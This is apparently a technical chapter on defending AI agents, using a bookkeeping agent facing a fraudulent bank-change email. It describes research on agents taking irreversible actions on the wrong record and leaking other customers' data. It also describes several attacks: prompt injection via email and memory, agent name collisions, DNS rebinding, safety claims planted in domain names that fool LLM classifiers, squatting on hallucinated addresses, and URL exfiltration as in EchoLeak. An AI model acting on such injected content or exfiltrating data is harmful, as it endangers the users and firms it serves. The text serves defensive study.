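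*AIP* also requires each identity document to include a signature made with the agent's own key, to expose tampering even if an intruder takes over the website. This protects only readers who already know the key, because an intruder could replace the key and sign the altered document with the new one.

Leong's monitor uses HMAC, a simpler method in which the same secret key creates and checks the signature. It suits a firm's memory store, where one organisation controls both ends. It would work less well between the firm and Northfield, because anyone who could check a message could also forge one, so neither company could prove to a court which of them had written it.

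With a message *m*, signature *σ*, key *k*, signed time *t* and nonce *n*, the monitor's rule is

Accept = Verify(*k*, *m*, *σ*) ∧ (−5 s ≤ now − *t* ≤ 300 s) ∧ *n* ∉ Used

The time limit and the nonce both guard against replay, in which an attacker copies a genuine message and sends it again. A replayed payment instruction has a valid signature because the real signer made it. The time limit stops old copies, and the list of used nonces stops recent ones. The time limit also lets the host delete a nonce once its message has expired.

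The lower limit of minus five seconds on a record's age fixes an earlier bug. The monitor originally rejected only records more than 300 seconds old, so a test record dated ten minutes in the future passed because its age was negative. Exploiting the bug would have required the signing key, but a carelessly written authorized program could have made records that stayed valid for longer than intended.

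Leong tested the monitor with 750 bad records, 150 of each kind: signed with the wrong key, altered after signing, out of date, reusing a nonce, or unsigned. The monitor rejected all 750 before any model saw them. The test checked whether the program works as designed and did not estimate how it would fare against an attacker who looked for mistakes in it. Still, the rejections did not depend on which model the agent used or how the attacker phrased the notice.

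The host must also reject an unsigned agent card where it expects a signed one. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an unsigned card still conforms to the A2A specification, which recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present. An attacker who cannot forge a signature could therefore leave it out. Fetching the card over HTTPS still gives evidence of which domain served it, but that evidence is lost if someone copies the card into a directory. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) notes that the protocol also makes authentication optional and leaves the method to existing web standards, so each host has to set its own minimum.

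### What a valid signature leaves unproved

A signature shows who signed the content, but the signer may not have written it. If the firm's mail reader signs everything it saves to the agent's memory, the Northfield email will have a valid signature from a trusted program when the agent retrieves it a week later, even though the words are still the sender's. The signed record should therefore include the sender's address and the result of the domain check. Signing memory also doesn't protect against false content that enters the context in other ways. In Leong's design, a false tool result skips the memory check unless the developer extends the check to tool results.

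To see what happens after a deceptive record gets in, Leong added a second check on the models' deletion calls. The host carried out a deletion only if it held a token, a credential that permits deletion within a particular directory. The models never saw the tokens. In 150 trials, a correctly signed record contained a deletion request but the host held no token. The models attempted 123 deletions, and the check blocked them all. It also blocked all 83 attempts to delete something outside a token's directory.

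The monitor could not stop an attacker who asked for something the token allowed. With a valid token and a target inside the permitted directory, the signed record induced a deletion in 31 of 42 trials. When Leong later gave the models more room to finish their answers, the number rose to 36. The monitor followed its policy each time, because nothing in the signature or the token showed whether the owner wanted those files deleted. A payment agent with a valid bank token would have the same problem.

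Proof of identity may even do harm if a model treats it as a reason for trust. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied systems in which one model, the orchestrator, distributes work among four others, one of which had a harmful goal. Labels showed the orchestrator which models came from its own family. Reversing these labels increased how often the orchestrator obtained the harmful model's response, from 25.9 to 74.6 per cent of tasks.

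When Mao and colleagues added proof that identity labels were genuine, the average harm score rose in all three agent programs they tested: from 17.6 to 24.1, from 20.6 to 23.4, and by a negligible 0.2 points. They used a single orchestrator, so the effect may not be general. They suggest, plausibly, that the proof made the label more persuasive, even though a model's family is no evidence of the goal someone has given it. Hiding the labels improved results in 20 of 24 comparisons across various measures, but it lowered the final harm in only one of the three programs. The safest use of a verified identity is probably in the host's code, where it can unlock specific permissions without being treated as evidence of good intent.

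### Two agents with the same name

Hosts can also lose track of an identity after establishing it. Suppose Northfield runs an A2A agent to answer questions about invoices, and the firm's host has connected to it and to several other suppliers' agents. One of the other agents then changes the name on its agent card to "Northfield Supplies". When the bookkeeping agent asks Northfield about the new bank account, the host sends the question to the wrong company.

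Kumar (2026), in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems*, found this weakness in seven open-source implementations from six organisations. The attacker does not need to break a signature or steal a password, but five conditions must hold:

- The host has admitted both agents to the same system.
- The attacker controls the name on one agent's card.
- The host's way of resolving duplicates favours the attacker's agent.
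- Something later selects an agent by that name.
- The genuine agent may receive data or do things that the attacker's agent may not.

An outsider with no admitted agent cannot carry out the attack. The risk is greatest in marketplaces and partner networks, where a host admits many parties that it trusts for different purposes.

| Implementation | What the host derives from the card's name | Which agent gets the request |
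|---|---|---|
| Google ADK for Python | Local agent name | The first match, after a warning |
| Google ADK for TypeScript | Local agent name | The first match |
| BeeAI Framework | Name of a tool for handing over tasks | The first match |
| UiPath LangChain | Name of a generated tool | The later one |
| Mozilla Any-Agent | Name of a generated tool | The later one |
| AutoDev | Entry in its list of clients | The later one |
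| Solace Agent Mesh | Registry entry, message topic and queue | Both share one route |

In controlled tests of every implementation except Solace's, a request meant for the trusted agent went to the attacker's connection. Solace uses a broker, a program that passes messages on through queues. Kumar showed that the trusted agent and the attacker's agent got the same address in Solace's implementation, but did not run a full broker. Depending on the broker's settings, the attacker might intercept the message, wait as a standby or only block delivery. In the Google tests, Kumar entered the duplicate local names by hand and found code that could copy them from agent cards, but did not show that an attacker could get such a card into a real Google Cloud project.

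A misdirected request can expose whatever the host puts in it, including documents and earlier conversation, and it lets the attacker write the reply. The tests did not show the attacker gaining the trusted agent's tools or any credential belonging only to that agent. However, Solace's software sends an object that may contain the caller's permissions or tokens, which could leak if the deployment has filled in the object and the attacker can read the queue. With UiPath and BeeAI, the attacker's reply reached a model that also had access to a privileged tool. A scripted stand-in for the model then used the tool, which shows that the reply can lead to tool use but not how often it would with a real model.

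For the bookkeeping firm, a false reply confirming the new account may do more damage than a leaked question about an invoice.

Kumar also examined seven implementations that did not have the problem. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel for .NET and its Agent Framework for Python reject duplicate names, as do Google's Java and Go kits and the Strands kit for TypeScript. The python-a2a library adds a suffix to the later name, and Agno routes by an identifier that the operator controls. Google's kits all use the same protocol, but not all of them avoided the problem.

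That is a reason not to blame the protocol alone. A2A requires a readable name on each card, but it has no stable identifier and no rule about duplicate names. Framework developers handled this in different ways, and the vulnerable frameworks kept the name but discarded the connection details that distinguished the two agents. Deployers then decide which agents to admit and what data to send them. Kumar recommends that the protocol's maintainers define a stable identity, that framework developers preserve it and reject ambiguous names, and that deployers control who can register or change a card.

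The unsafe pattern has spread. The A2A project's own samples contained at least six instances of it, and a code search found the same line in 83 public repositories. Many of those repositories are copies or tutorials, so the number does not measure how many live systems are vulnerable. Anbiaee and colleagues point out a related gap in MCP, which does not require hosts to validate which provider an executable tool belongs to. A host connected to several servers may therefore run the wrong provider's tool.

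### Routing by an identity fixed at enrolment

To deliver a request, a host that routes by name has to pick one of the admitted agents whose cards have that name. This is easy when only one agent has the name, but any admitted agent that can edit its own card can copy it. If the host always takes the first or last match, the attacker can try to get into that position. Rejecting duplicates keeps the request away from the attacker, but it may also let the attacker cut Northfield off by copying its name.

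The host needs an identifier that belongs to exactly one agent and that the agent cannot change. An identifier on the agent's card is not enough, because another agent could copy it. Instead, the host can create an identifier when it first admits the agent and tie it to the endpoint or signing key it verified at that time. It then routes every request by that identifier and uses the agent's name only for display.

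Kumar sets out most of the following practical rules. Updating a card may change the displayed name, but a new endpoint or key should require a fresh check. The host should attach credentials only after it has resolved the identifier, or it might send Northfield's token to another company. A message broker needs to use the same identifier for its queues. If a model chooses between agents by name, the host should give each agent a unique label and refuse any call that could refer to more than one.

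The firm can treat its suppliers in the same way. It assigns Northfield a supplier number when the relationship begins and stores the verified domain, telephone number and bank account under it. When an email arrives, the host compares the signing domain with the stored one and does not use the name in the email to find the record. The firm can then treat a new account number as a proposed change to that record and confirm it using details it already holds. These checks depend on the original enrolment, because if the firm enrolled an impostor as Northfield, every later check would confirm the impostor.

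## Addresses and where a call really goes

Once the firm knows who sent the Northfield email, it still has to find out where the link leads and who holds the new bank account. The link and the account number are both addresses. The name of a software package is also an address, because an installer downloads whatever somebody has published under that name.

A link labeled "Northfield bank details" can open a page on any server. Some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before sending a transfer, but the account number still determines where the money goes.

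An agent can end up with a wrong address in three ways. An attacker can supply the address, as the sender of the Northfield email may have done. An attacker can disguise the address to resemble one the firm trusts. Or the model can generate an incorrect address that an attacker predicted and has already registered.

### From a URL to a server

Suppose the email links to `pay.northfield.example/bank?invoice=4417`. The host's fetch tool opens it in four steps:

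1. It parses the text, splitting it into a domain name (`pay.northfield.example`), a path (`/bank`) and a query (`invoice=4417`). The domain name determines which server receives the request, and the path and query go to that server as part of it.
2. It looks up the name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a worldwide directory that returns an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. Whoever controls the domain chooses the number.
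3. It connects to that IP address. Under HTTPS, the server has to present a certificate for the domain name and prove that it holds the matching private key.
4. It reads the response. If the response is a redirect, which contains another URL, most fetch tools follow it automatically and start again at the first step.

The registrable domain is the part of the name that somebody registers, here `northfield.example`. Its owner can add anything to the left of it, such as `pay`. People tend to read from the left, so they may not notice that `northfield.example.invoices.test` belongs to the owner of `invoices.test`. Programs work from the right, using a list of endings that have two parts, such as `.co.uk`.

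Two programs can also parse an unusual URL differently. For example, text before an @ sign is a user name and doesn't affect the destination, but a poorly written checker may treat it as the domain. The host should parse each URL once and use the result for both the check and the connection.

A valid certificate shows that the server's operator controls the domain name, not that the domain belongs to Northfield. A fraudster can get one for a lookalike domain as easily as Northfield can for its own.

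### When the destination changes after a check

A host may approve a URL and still connect to the wrong machine. Redirects are the simplest cause. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) cites them as one reason a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on an approved domain and end on an attacker's. The host can turn off automatic redirects and check each new URL the same way it checked the first.

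Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is an attack that makes a server send a request the attacker could not send directly. The bookkeeping agent's host may be inside the firm's network, where the accounts database accepts connections from any office machine without a password. Cloud providers often make credentials available at an internal address that only programs on the rented machine can reach. An outsider can't connect to either, but can email the agent a link to one. If the agent opens it, the response enters the context, and an injected instruction could then make the agent send it out. To prevent this, the host looks up the domain and refuses to connect if the IP address is in a private or internal range. Checking the domain name alone would not help, because an attacker can point an innocent-looking public name at an internal machine.

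DNS rebinding defeats a careless version of that check. The attacker registers a domain, runs its DNS server, and marks each response as valid for only a second or so. When the host checks the domain, the attacker's server returns a harmless public IP address. When the fetch tool then looks up the same domain to connect, the server returns an internal address. The URL hasn't changed, so comparing it with the approved text doesn't reveal the switch. The remedy is to look up the domain once, check the IP address, and connect to that same address. HTTPS also makes the attack harder, since an internal server normally has no certificate for the attacker's domain, but many internal services don't use HTTPS.

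The host can't observe some changes in where a call goes. If an approved server fetches another address itself and passes on the reply, the host connects only to the approved server.

### Disguised addresses

A fraudster who can't use Northfield's domain can register a similar one, with a misspelling (typosquatting) or an extra word such as "payments" (combosquatting). Some security tools now ask language models whether such names look suspicious, which gives fraudsters a reason to choose words that will influence a model.

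Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026), in *ClaimMirage*, tested what happens when a domain name includes a claim to be safe. They misspelled the names of 64 brands, added "developer-test", and inserted one of ten claims. Five were denials of risk, such as "not-phishing", and five were endorsements, such as "official". Each claim had a control of the same length, such as "not-archived" for "not-phishing". Five open models then decided whether each name should raise an alert. With 54 names per brand, 18 versions of the prompt and two rounds, this made 622,080 judgments. Their main measure was

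alert-rate gap = alert rate for control names − alert rate for names with claims

A positive gap means the claims helped the attacker. The table shows some of the gaps, in percentage points, for claims placed inside the registrable domain. In all three columns, the model was prompted to act as a security classifier.

| Model | Denials, brand's real domain supplied | The same, with the name split into labelled parts | Endorsements, no brand or domain supplied |
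|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 19.8 | −65.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.7 | 48.9 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 51.9 | −18.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0 | 1.4 | −7.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.2 | 3.6 | −17.0 |

Denials cut Llama's alerts from 90.2 to 44.8 per cent, even though the prompt contained the real domain for comparison. Splitting the name into parts more than halved Llama's gap but more than doubled Gemma 12B's. When the prompt named no brand, endorsements raised Llama's alerts from 32.3 to 98.0 per cent, so a fraudster who added "official" would have made detection more likely. Gemma 27B did best, flagging every altered name and none of the brands' real domains when the prompt supplied the real domain and left the name whole.

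The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. In one setting, Llama's alert rate for names with "not-phishing" was 73.4 points lower than for names with "daily-record", but 2.3 points higher than for names with "not-archived". So the denial of phishing can't explain the drop, and the "not-" form that both phrases share may have mattered more. Chiba and colleagues made up all the names from a single pattern and registered none of them, so the gaps don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. None of the five models they tested was a leading commercial model.

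The bookkeeping firm has Northfield's domain on file, so it doesn't need a model to judge the link. The host can compare the link's registrable domain with the stored one, character by character, and no claim in the name can change the result. A model's judgement is more useful for domains the firm has never dealt with. Even then, Chiba and colleagues advise developers to get independent evidence before letting a claim of safety suppress an alert.

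### Invented addresses

Sometimes an agent has to supply an address itself, such as when a programmer asks a coding agent to download a project by name. On GitHub, a site that hosts software, a project's address consists of its owner's user name and the project's name. People often forget the owner's name, and a model that doesn't know it usually makes up a plausible one.

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models for commands to download 15 popular projects, 100 times for each project. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and five from 2013 to 2018.

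| Model | Wrong address, projects from 2025 | Wrong address, older projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |

Spira and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which probably included the older projects and few of the newer ones. In 27 per cent of responses about the newer projects, the invented owner did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered the name. Many guesses were also predictable. For 26 of the 60 combinations of model and project, one address accounted for more than half of the responses.

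To see whether the mistake could cause harm, the researchers registered an address that models often invented for another project and put a harmless copy of the project there. Six coding assistants each fetched the copy in 7 to 20 of 20 trials. The researchers then added malicious instructions to the downloaded files on their own machine, and the whole attack succeeded in 20 to 65 per cent of trials, depending on the assistant.

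In 1,381 runs of the assistant Cursor CLI, the address was correct 93.4 per cent of the time when the agent searched before fetching and 0.9 per cent of the time when it didn't. The agents chose whether to search, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, such as the model or the project. But the pattern also held within a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which across the newer projects got every address right when it searched and every one wrong when it didn't.

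Developers can't rely on an agent to search unprompted. When told to "clone" one project, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95 per cent of runs and Sonnet 4.5 in none. When asked to print the clone command instead, Gemini searched in 10 per cent and Sonnet in 80 per cent. Spira and colleagues therefore suggest building the search into the fetch tool, so that the agent can't skip it. Even this would not always work. For one project whose name clashed with another's, Gemini searched every time but still chose a wrong address in 55 per cent of runs.

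Assistants made similar mistakes with skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that extend what an assistant can do. ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw assistant, gives each skill a display name and a separate identifier. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills by display name. In 127 of 140 trials, it chose an identifier that an attacker could have registered. The researchers chose skills whose names were easy to get wrong, so the 91 per cent rate is not an average for the marketplace. But one of these skills was the site's second most downloaded, and four models failed to choose its correct identifier in any of 40 trials. Searching did not help with three skills documented in Chinese, because the correct entry was not among the first ten results for an English request.

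Models make fewer mistakes with package names in everyday programming. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave each of five models about 40,000 programming questions in April 2026, then checked the package names in their answers against the live Python and JavaScript registries.

| Model | Invented names, as a share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
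|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other because it gave no usable code for 31.5 per cent of the questions. Churilov reused the questions from an earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, which found average rates of 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones. Compared with those averages, commercial models have improved little since 2024, while DeepSeek's open model has caught up with them.

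These figures come from the fourth version of the study, dated November 2026. Earlier versions, published from May onward, gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10 per cent, but they relied on outdated package lists and counted some correct import statements as invented packages.

The difference between Churilov's 4 or 5 per cent and the 92 per cent average in the GitHub experiment comes largely from the questions. Churilov used ordinary programming questions that were already public by January 2025, whereas Spira and colleagues chose projects that were mostly too new for the models to know. An agent's risk therefore depends heavily on how new its target is. Churilov did not test agents that could search.

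All five models invented 104 package names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. So far, few people seem to be trying this. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Others may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names. Churilov accidentally made the list of shared names public during that time, but people registered those names no more often than the rest. The sample was too small to detect anything except a large increase. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past, which is a more immediate concern.

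The common precaution of checking that a package exists before installing it does little for security. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails harmlessly anyway, and if an attacker has registered it, the check passes. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a classifier that judges registered packages by details such as the number of maintainers. In tests that relied mainly on a small Llama model, half of the 179 flags were for packages that existed. Those flags are only suspicions, and 36 of them were for a single name, the one programmers use to import a well-known image library. A firm that knows what software it needs can instead let the agent install only packages that a person has reviewed.

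Nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for invented addresses. When Spira and colleagues reported their findings, GitHub replied that letting people register unused names is expected behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI said model errors were outside the scope of their bug bounty programmes. ClawHub agreed there was a supply-chain risk and said it was considering reserving likely wrong names and requiring a search before installation. For now, the host's developer is in the best position to act. If the finance manager asks the bookkeeping agent to check Northfield's website, the host can require an address copied exactly from the supplier record and refuse one the model has composed.

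### Requests that carry data out

A request to the wrong address can do harm even if the agent ignores the reply. The server receives the whole URL and usually keeps it in a log. OpenAI explains that an attacker can exploit this by planting an instruction that makes the model add private information to a URL on the attacker's server. The attacker can then read the information in the log. The user may not notice, because applications load images and link previews in the background.

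A list of approved domains, the natural defence, can fail if it includes a server that fetches other addresses on request. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that became known in 2025, exposed this weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking anything. The attack got past a filter for injected instructions and a feature that removed links. The remaining obstacle was a content security policy, which lists the domains a page may load images and other content from. That list included a Microsoft Teams proxy, which was such a server, and the attack sent the data out through it. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out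 of 10 and cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in the wild. Microsoft has since patched it.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis (2026) reported another set of flaws in Copilot, which it called SearchLeak. This attack needed one click from the user. According to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the approved intermediary was Bing, and a request-forgery flaw in its image search let attackers pass data through it to their own servers. Approving a domain therefore also means approving any address its servers will fetch or redirect to at an outsider's request.

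OpenAI's agents check the exact URL, not only the domain. The company runs a crawler that builds an index of public URLs and has no access to users' conversations. If a URL is already in that index, the agent can fetch it automatically. A URL with a customer's bank balance added to it is very unlikely to be there. For URLs outside the index, the system tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user. In a later account, OpenAI calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it can show the user the information that would be sent and ask for confirmation, or block the request. The mechanism also covers searches in Deep Research, since a search query can contain private data too.

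The check doesn't close the channel completely. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* is by a security researcher who reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in 2023. He calls the change a significant improvement but notes that an agent's choice between known pages can still carry information. If an attacker has *N* pages in the index, each visit can reveal up to log₂ *N* bits. With 1,024 pages, that is 10 bits per visit, so two visits could reveal a six-digit security code, while a long document would take hundreds. The researcher suggests stopping agents from visiting the same URL twice in a session, which would make this kind of leak harder. He also warns that developers may forget to apply the safeguard everywhere, as happened when OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version.

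A check inside the fetch tool also misses requests that other programs make. PromptArmor, a security firm, points out that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch previews of links in messages. If an injected instruction makes an agent put private data in a link, fetching the preview can send that data to the attacker before anyone clicks. The host therefore has to check the links in the agent's messages as well as the pages the agent opens.

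A leak is also harder to repair than most damage to files, because a backup can restore a deleted file but cannot undo the leak of a secret. For this reason, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin course slides, advises blocking outgoing connections except to listed servers. The bookkeeping agent's list could contain only the mail server, the supplier records and the bank. The agent doesn't need to open the link in the Northfield email, since the page would probably repeat what the sender already wrote. But the mail server can forward data to anyone, so the firm also has to limit whom the agent may email.

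### The order of the checks

For a web address, the host can check in this order:

| Check | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Take the address from the firm's own records, and treat one from a message or from the model as unconfirmed | A record that somebody has already altered |
| Parse the URL once and compare its registrable domain with the one on file | Pages on that domain that other people control |
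| Look up the domain once, reject internal IP addresses, and connect to the IP address that passed | A public server run by the attacker |
| Require a valid certificate for the domain | A certificate for the attacker's own domain |
| Examine the full URL and anything else the request would send | Small leaks through the choice of page, and requests made by other programs |
| Repeat all of these checks for every redirect | Addresses that an approved server fetches itself |

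A request that passes every check can still return a page with false statements. The checks will also stop some legitimate requests, for example if Northfield moves its website or sends customers to a payment company with a different domain. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings. For a bookkeeping agent that deals with a few dozen suppliers, a person can review each new domain once and add it to the record, but that would be impractical for an agent that browses the whole web.

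### Confirming the new account number

A bank account number has no domain to compare and no certificate to check. Many account numbers contain check digits, but these only catch typing errors. The firm has to ask Northfield, using contact details it already had before the email arrived:

1. The host compares the account number in the proposed payment with the one in Northfield's record, finds that they differ, and holds the payment.
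2. A member of staff calls the phone number in the record. They ignore any number in the email, on the invoice or on the linked page, because whoever wrote the message chose those too.
3. They ask Northfield to state its account details, without reading out the new number first. Someone in a hurry may say yes to a number they haven't checked.
4. If the details match, the member of staff updates the record. The agent has no permission to do this.

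A small test payment does not replace the call if the firm then asks by email whether the money arrived, because a thief with access to the mailbox could truthfully answer yes.

The phone call helps because an attacker now has to control two channels. If *E* means that the attacker controls the mailbox and *T* that the attacker controls the phone line, the chance of both is

P(*E* and *T*) = P(*E*) × P(*T* | *E*)

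The last term is the chance that someone who already controls the mailbox also controls the phone. It is usually small, but if Northfield uses an internet phone service whose password can be reset from that mailbox, the chance could be large, and the call would then add little protection.

The call also can't expose a dishonest employee at Northfield who answers the phone and gives their own account number. It also fails if an attacker has already changed the phone number on file, perhaps by sending an email about a new office weeks earlier. Before the firm updates a supplier's contact details, it should therefore confirm the change using the old ones.

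## Lookup results that are false, incomplete or about the wrong record

The phone call to confirm Northfield's new account number is reliable only if the phone number in the supplier record is correct. The agent finds that record by searching for a name, and the search might return another company's record, an old version of the right one, or only the first of several matches.

A false lookup result can mislead an agent even if it contains no instruction. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) put text in web pages where software would read it but people would not see it. Over 44 questions, Gemini 3 Flash recommended a product once when the hidden text ordered it to, and eight times over another 44 runs when the text presented the same recommendation as evidence. Training can teach a model to ignore commands in search results, but the model still has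 to use the facts in them.

Whether a result is safe to act on depends on four separate questions:

| Question | What would answer it | How it could go wrong with the supplier record |
|---|---|---|
| Is the result authentic? | A signature, or a secure connection to a known server | An impostor's server sent the record |
| Is it true? | Evidence that someone gathered separately | A clerk mistyped the account number |
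| Is it complete? | A list of every match, or a total | The search returned one of two matching suppliers |
| Is it about what the user meant? | A detail that only one record has, or the user's answer | The record belongs to the other supplier |

Checking signatures and addresses shows only whether a record is authentic. The firm's own database can return a genuine record with a correct account number, but if the record is for a different company, the money will still go to the wrong place.

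### A standard for acting on a result

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, studied requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". A user who says this takes for granted that only one reservation fits. Linguists call this a presupposition, and listeners normally accept it unless something contradicts it. An agent's search can contradict it by returning two reservations.

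Their standard allows an action only if every claim behind it meets at least one of these conditions:

- The agent has seen that the claim holds, for example because a search that lists every match returned one.
- The agent has asked about the claim, and the user has settled it in favour of the action or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- The agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

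As a formula, an action *a* that carries out an instruction *u* is licensed under this condition:

Licensed(*a*) ⇔ for every *φ* ∈ Π(*u*): (*σ* ⊆ *φ*) ∨ (*φ* ∈ *Q* ∩ *V*) ∨ (*φ* ∈ *D*)

Π(*u*) is the set of claims the instruction *u* depends on. *σ* is the set of situations that could have produced what the agent has observed, and *φ* is the set of situations in which a given claim is true. So *σ* ⊆ *φ* means the claim is true in every situation the agent has not ruled out. *Q* contains the claims the agent has asked the user about, *V* contains those the user then approved, and *D* contains the claims the agent has disclosed in time.

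Suppose the search returns one reservation and a total of two. Every situation left in *σ* has two matching reservations, so the claim that only one fits is false, and the agent has to ask which one the user means or find out some other way. If the search returns only the first match and no total, *σ* includes situations with one matching reservation and situations with more, so the claim is undecided even if there is only one.

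This standard is strict because it requires the agent to ask a question every time a search returns only the first match, however unlikely a second match may be. Other researchers weigh the value of a question against the trouble of answering it, which makes more sense for harmless actions. For a payment to a supplier, an unnecessary question does much less harm than a mistake, and a search that lists every match removes the need for most of the questions.

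### Why more caution cannot replace a better lookup

Zhao and colleagues also proved a limit on what any agent can do. Imagine two databases, one with a single matching record and one with two, and tools that return the same results from both. The agent chooses each step from what it has read so far. Since it has read the same things in both cases, it makes each choice with the same probability, and the next result is the same again. This continues until the agent asks a question or acts. If *α*₁ and *α*₂ are its probabilities of acting before it asks anything, with one matching record and with two, then

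*α*₁ = *α*₂

If the results differ slightly, the two probabilities differ by at most *ε*, the largest difference between the databases in the probability of any set of transcripts.

The same reasoning applies to an added safeguard, such as a warning in the system prompt or a second model that reviews the transcript. If the safeguard uses only information available to the agent, it reduces action by the same amount whether or not a second record exists. Asking the user or running a new kind of lookup can reveal whether there is one.

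### A first match, a count and a full list

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 tasks to test agents, each with a search tool, a tool for opening a record and an action that could not be undone. They ran every task five times in each condition, on 36 earlier agents and on three of the newest models available in October 2026. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent took the action.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
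|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| The same, with the limit mentioned in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| The same, with a note in the result that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| The first of two matches and a total of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

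When the results gave no sign of the second record, even the newest models acted almost as often as they did when there was only one match. That failure was mostly the tool's fault, because it described its results as if they were complete. Results that give a total of two are different, because that total contradicts the request. Most earlier agents could report the total correctly when asked, yet they still acted in 54 per cent of runs.

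The earlier agents often did not open the second record, although doing so took only one call. They acted in 8 per cent of the runs in which they opened it and 74 per cent of the runs in which they did not. Opening the record may not explain the whole difference, because more cautious agents may be more likely to open it. But raising the reasoning effort of a single model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the record from 8 to 95 per cent and reduced the share in which it acted from 95 to 3 per cent. The three newest models opened the second record every time.

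Adding a line to the system prompt that told agents to stop and ask when several records fit cut how often earlier agents acted after the search reported a total of two matches, from 54 to 9 per cent. The line helped less than this drop might suggest, because 16 of the 36 agents acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record fitted. Only seven learned to act when one record fitted and hold back when several did. When the search returned only the first match, every agent acted about as often with two matching records as with one, within nine percentage points, as the proof predicts.

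What the user says can make the problem worse. Among 18 agents that acted reliably on a single match, adding "There is only one" to the request raised the rate of action from 65 to 78 per cent when the lookup reported a total of two matches. A false claim about the record to be changed had the opposite effect. In another set of tasks, users asked for something like the deletion of a folder whose record showed one file inside. Agents acted in 67 per cent of runs when the user made no claim about the contents, but in 28 per cent when the user said the folder was empty. These agents seem to have checked claims about the record they were going to change, but trusted claims about other records.

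Giving the agents an undo tool did not solve the problem either. Some acted more often when they had one. But of the 12 agents that acted after the lookup reported a total of two matches, 11 told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs.

### Two customers with the same name

The next experiment used tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop. One of its tools finds a customer by name and postcode and returns the first match. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks, then ran 13 earlier agents on those tasks. A language model played the customer, who knew their own street address.

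Agents changed the added customer's account or used their payment method in 25.8 per cent of conversations when that customer came first in the database, and in none when that customer came second. The table averages the two orders, except in the rows for a single customer and the street check.

| What the lookup returned | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's details | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
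|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer, with no namesake | – | – | – | 66.0% |
| The first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with part of each address masked | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Nothing until the street matched | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Listing both customers reduced mistakes, but agents then read both profiles to tell them apart and repeated private details in the conversation. When the house numbers were masked, the agent leaked the street names instead, by reading out both and asking the customer to choose.

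The street check in the last row compares addresses on the server. If two customers match, the tool returns an error asking for a street, and it returns a record only when the street fits exactly one customer. The agent never receives the other customer's data, so it cannot leak that data or confuse the two customers. The zeros follow from this design when the customer is truthful and knows the address. The more informative result is that the check did not reduce the number of completed tasks.

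The check creates its own privacy risk. The error reveals that another customer has the same name and postcode, and anyone who knows the right street can get into the account. Because the check distinguishes between two customers without authenticating either of them, Zhao and colleagues advise adding proper authentication. They did not test customers who lied or had forgotten their address.

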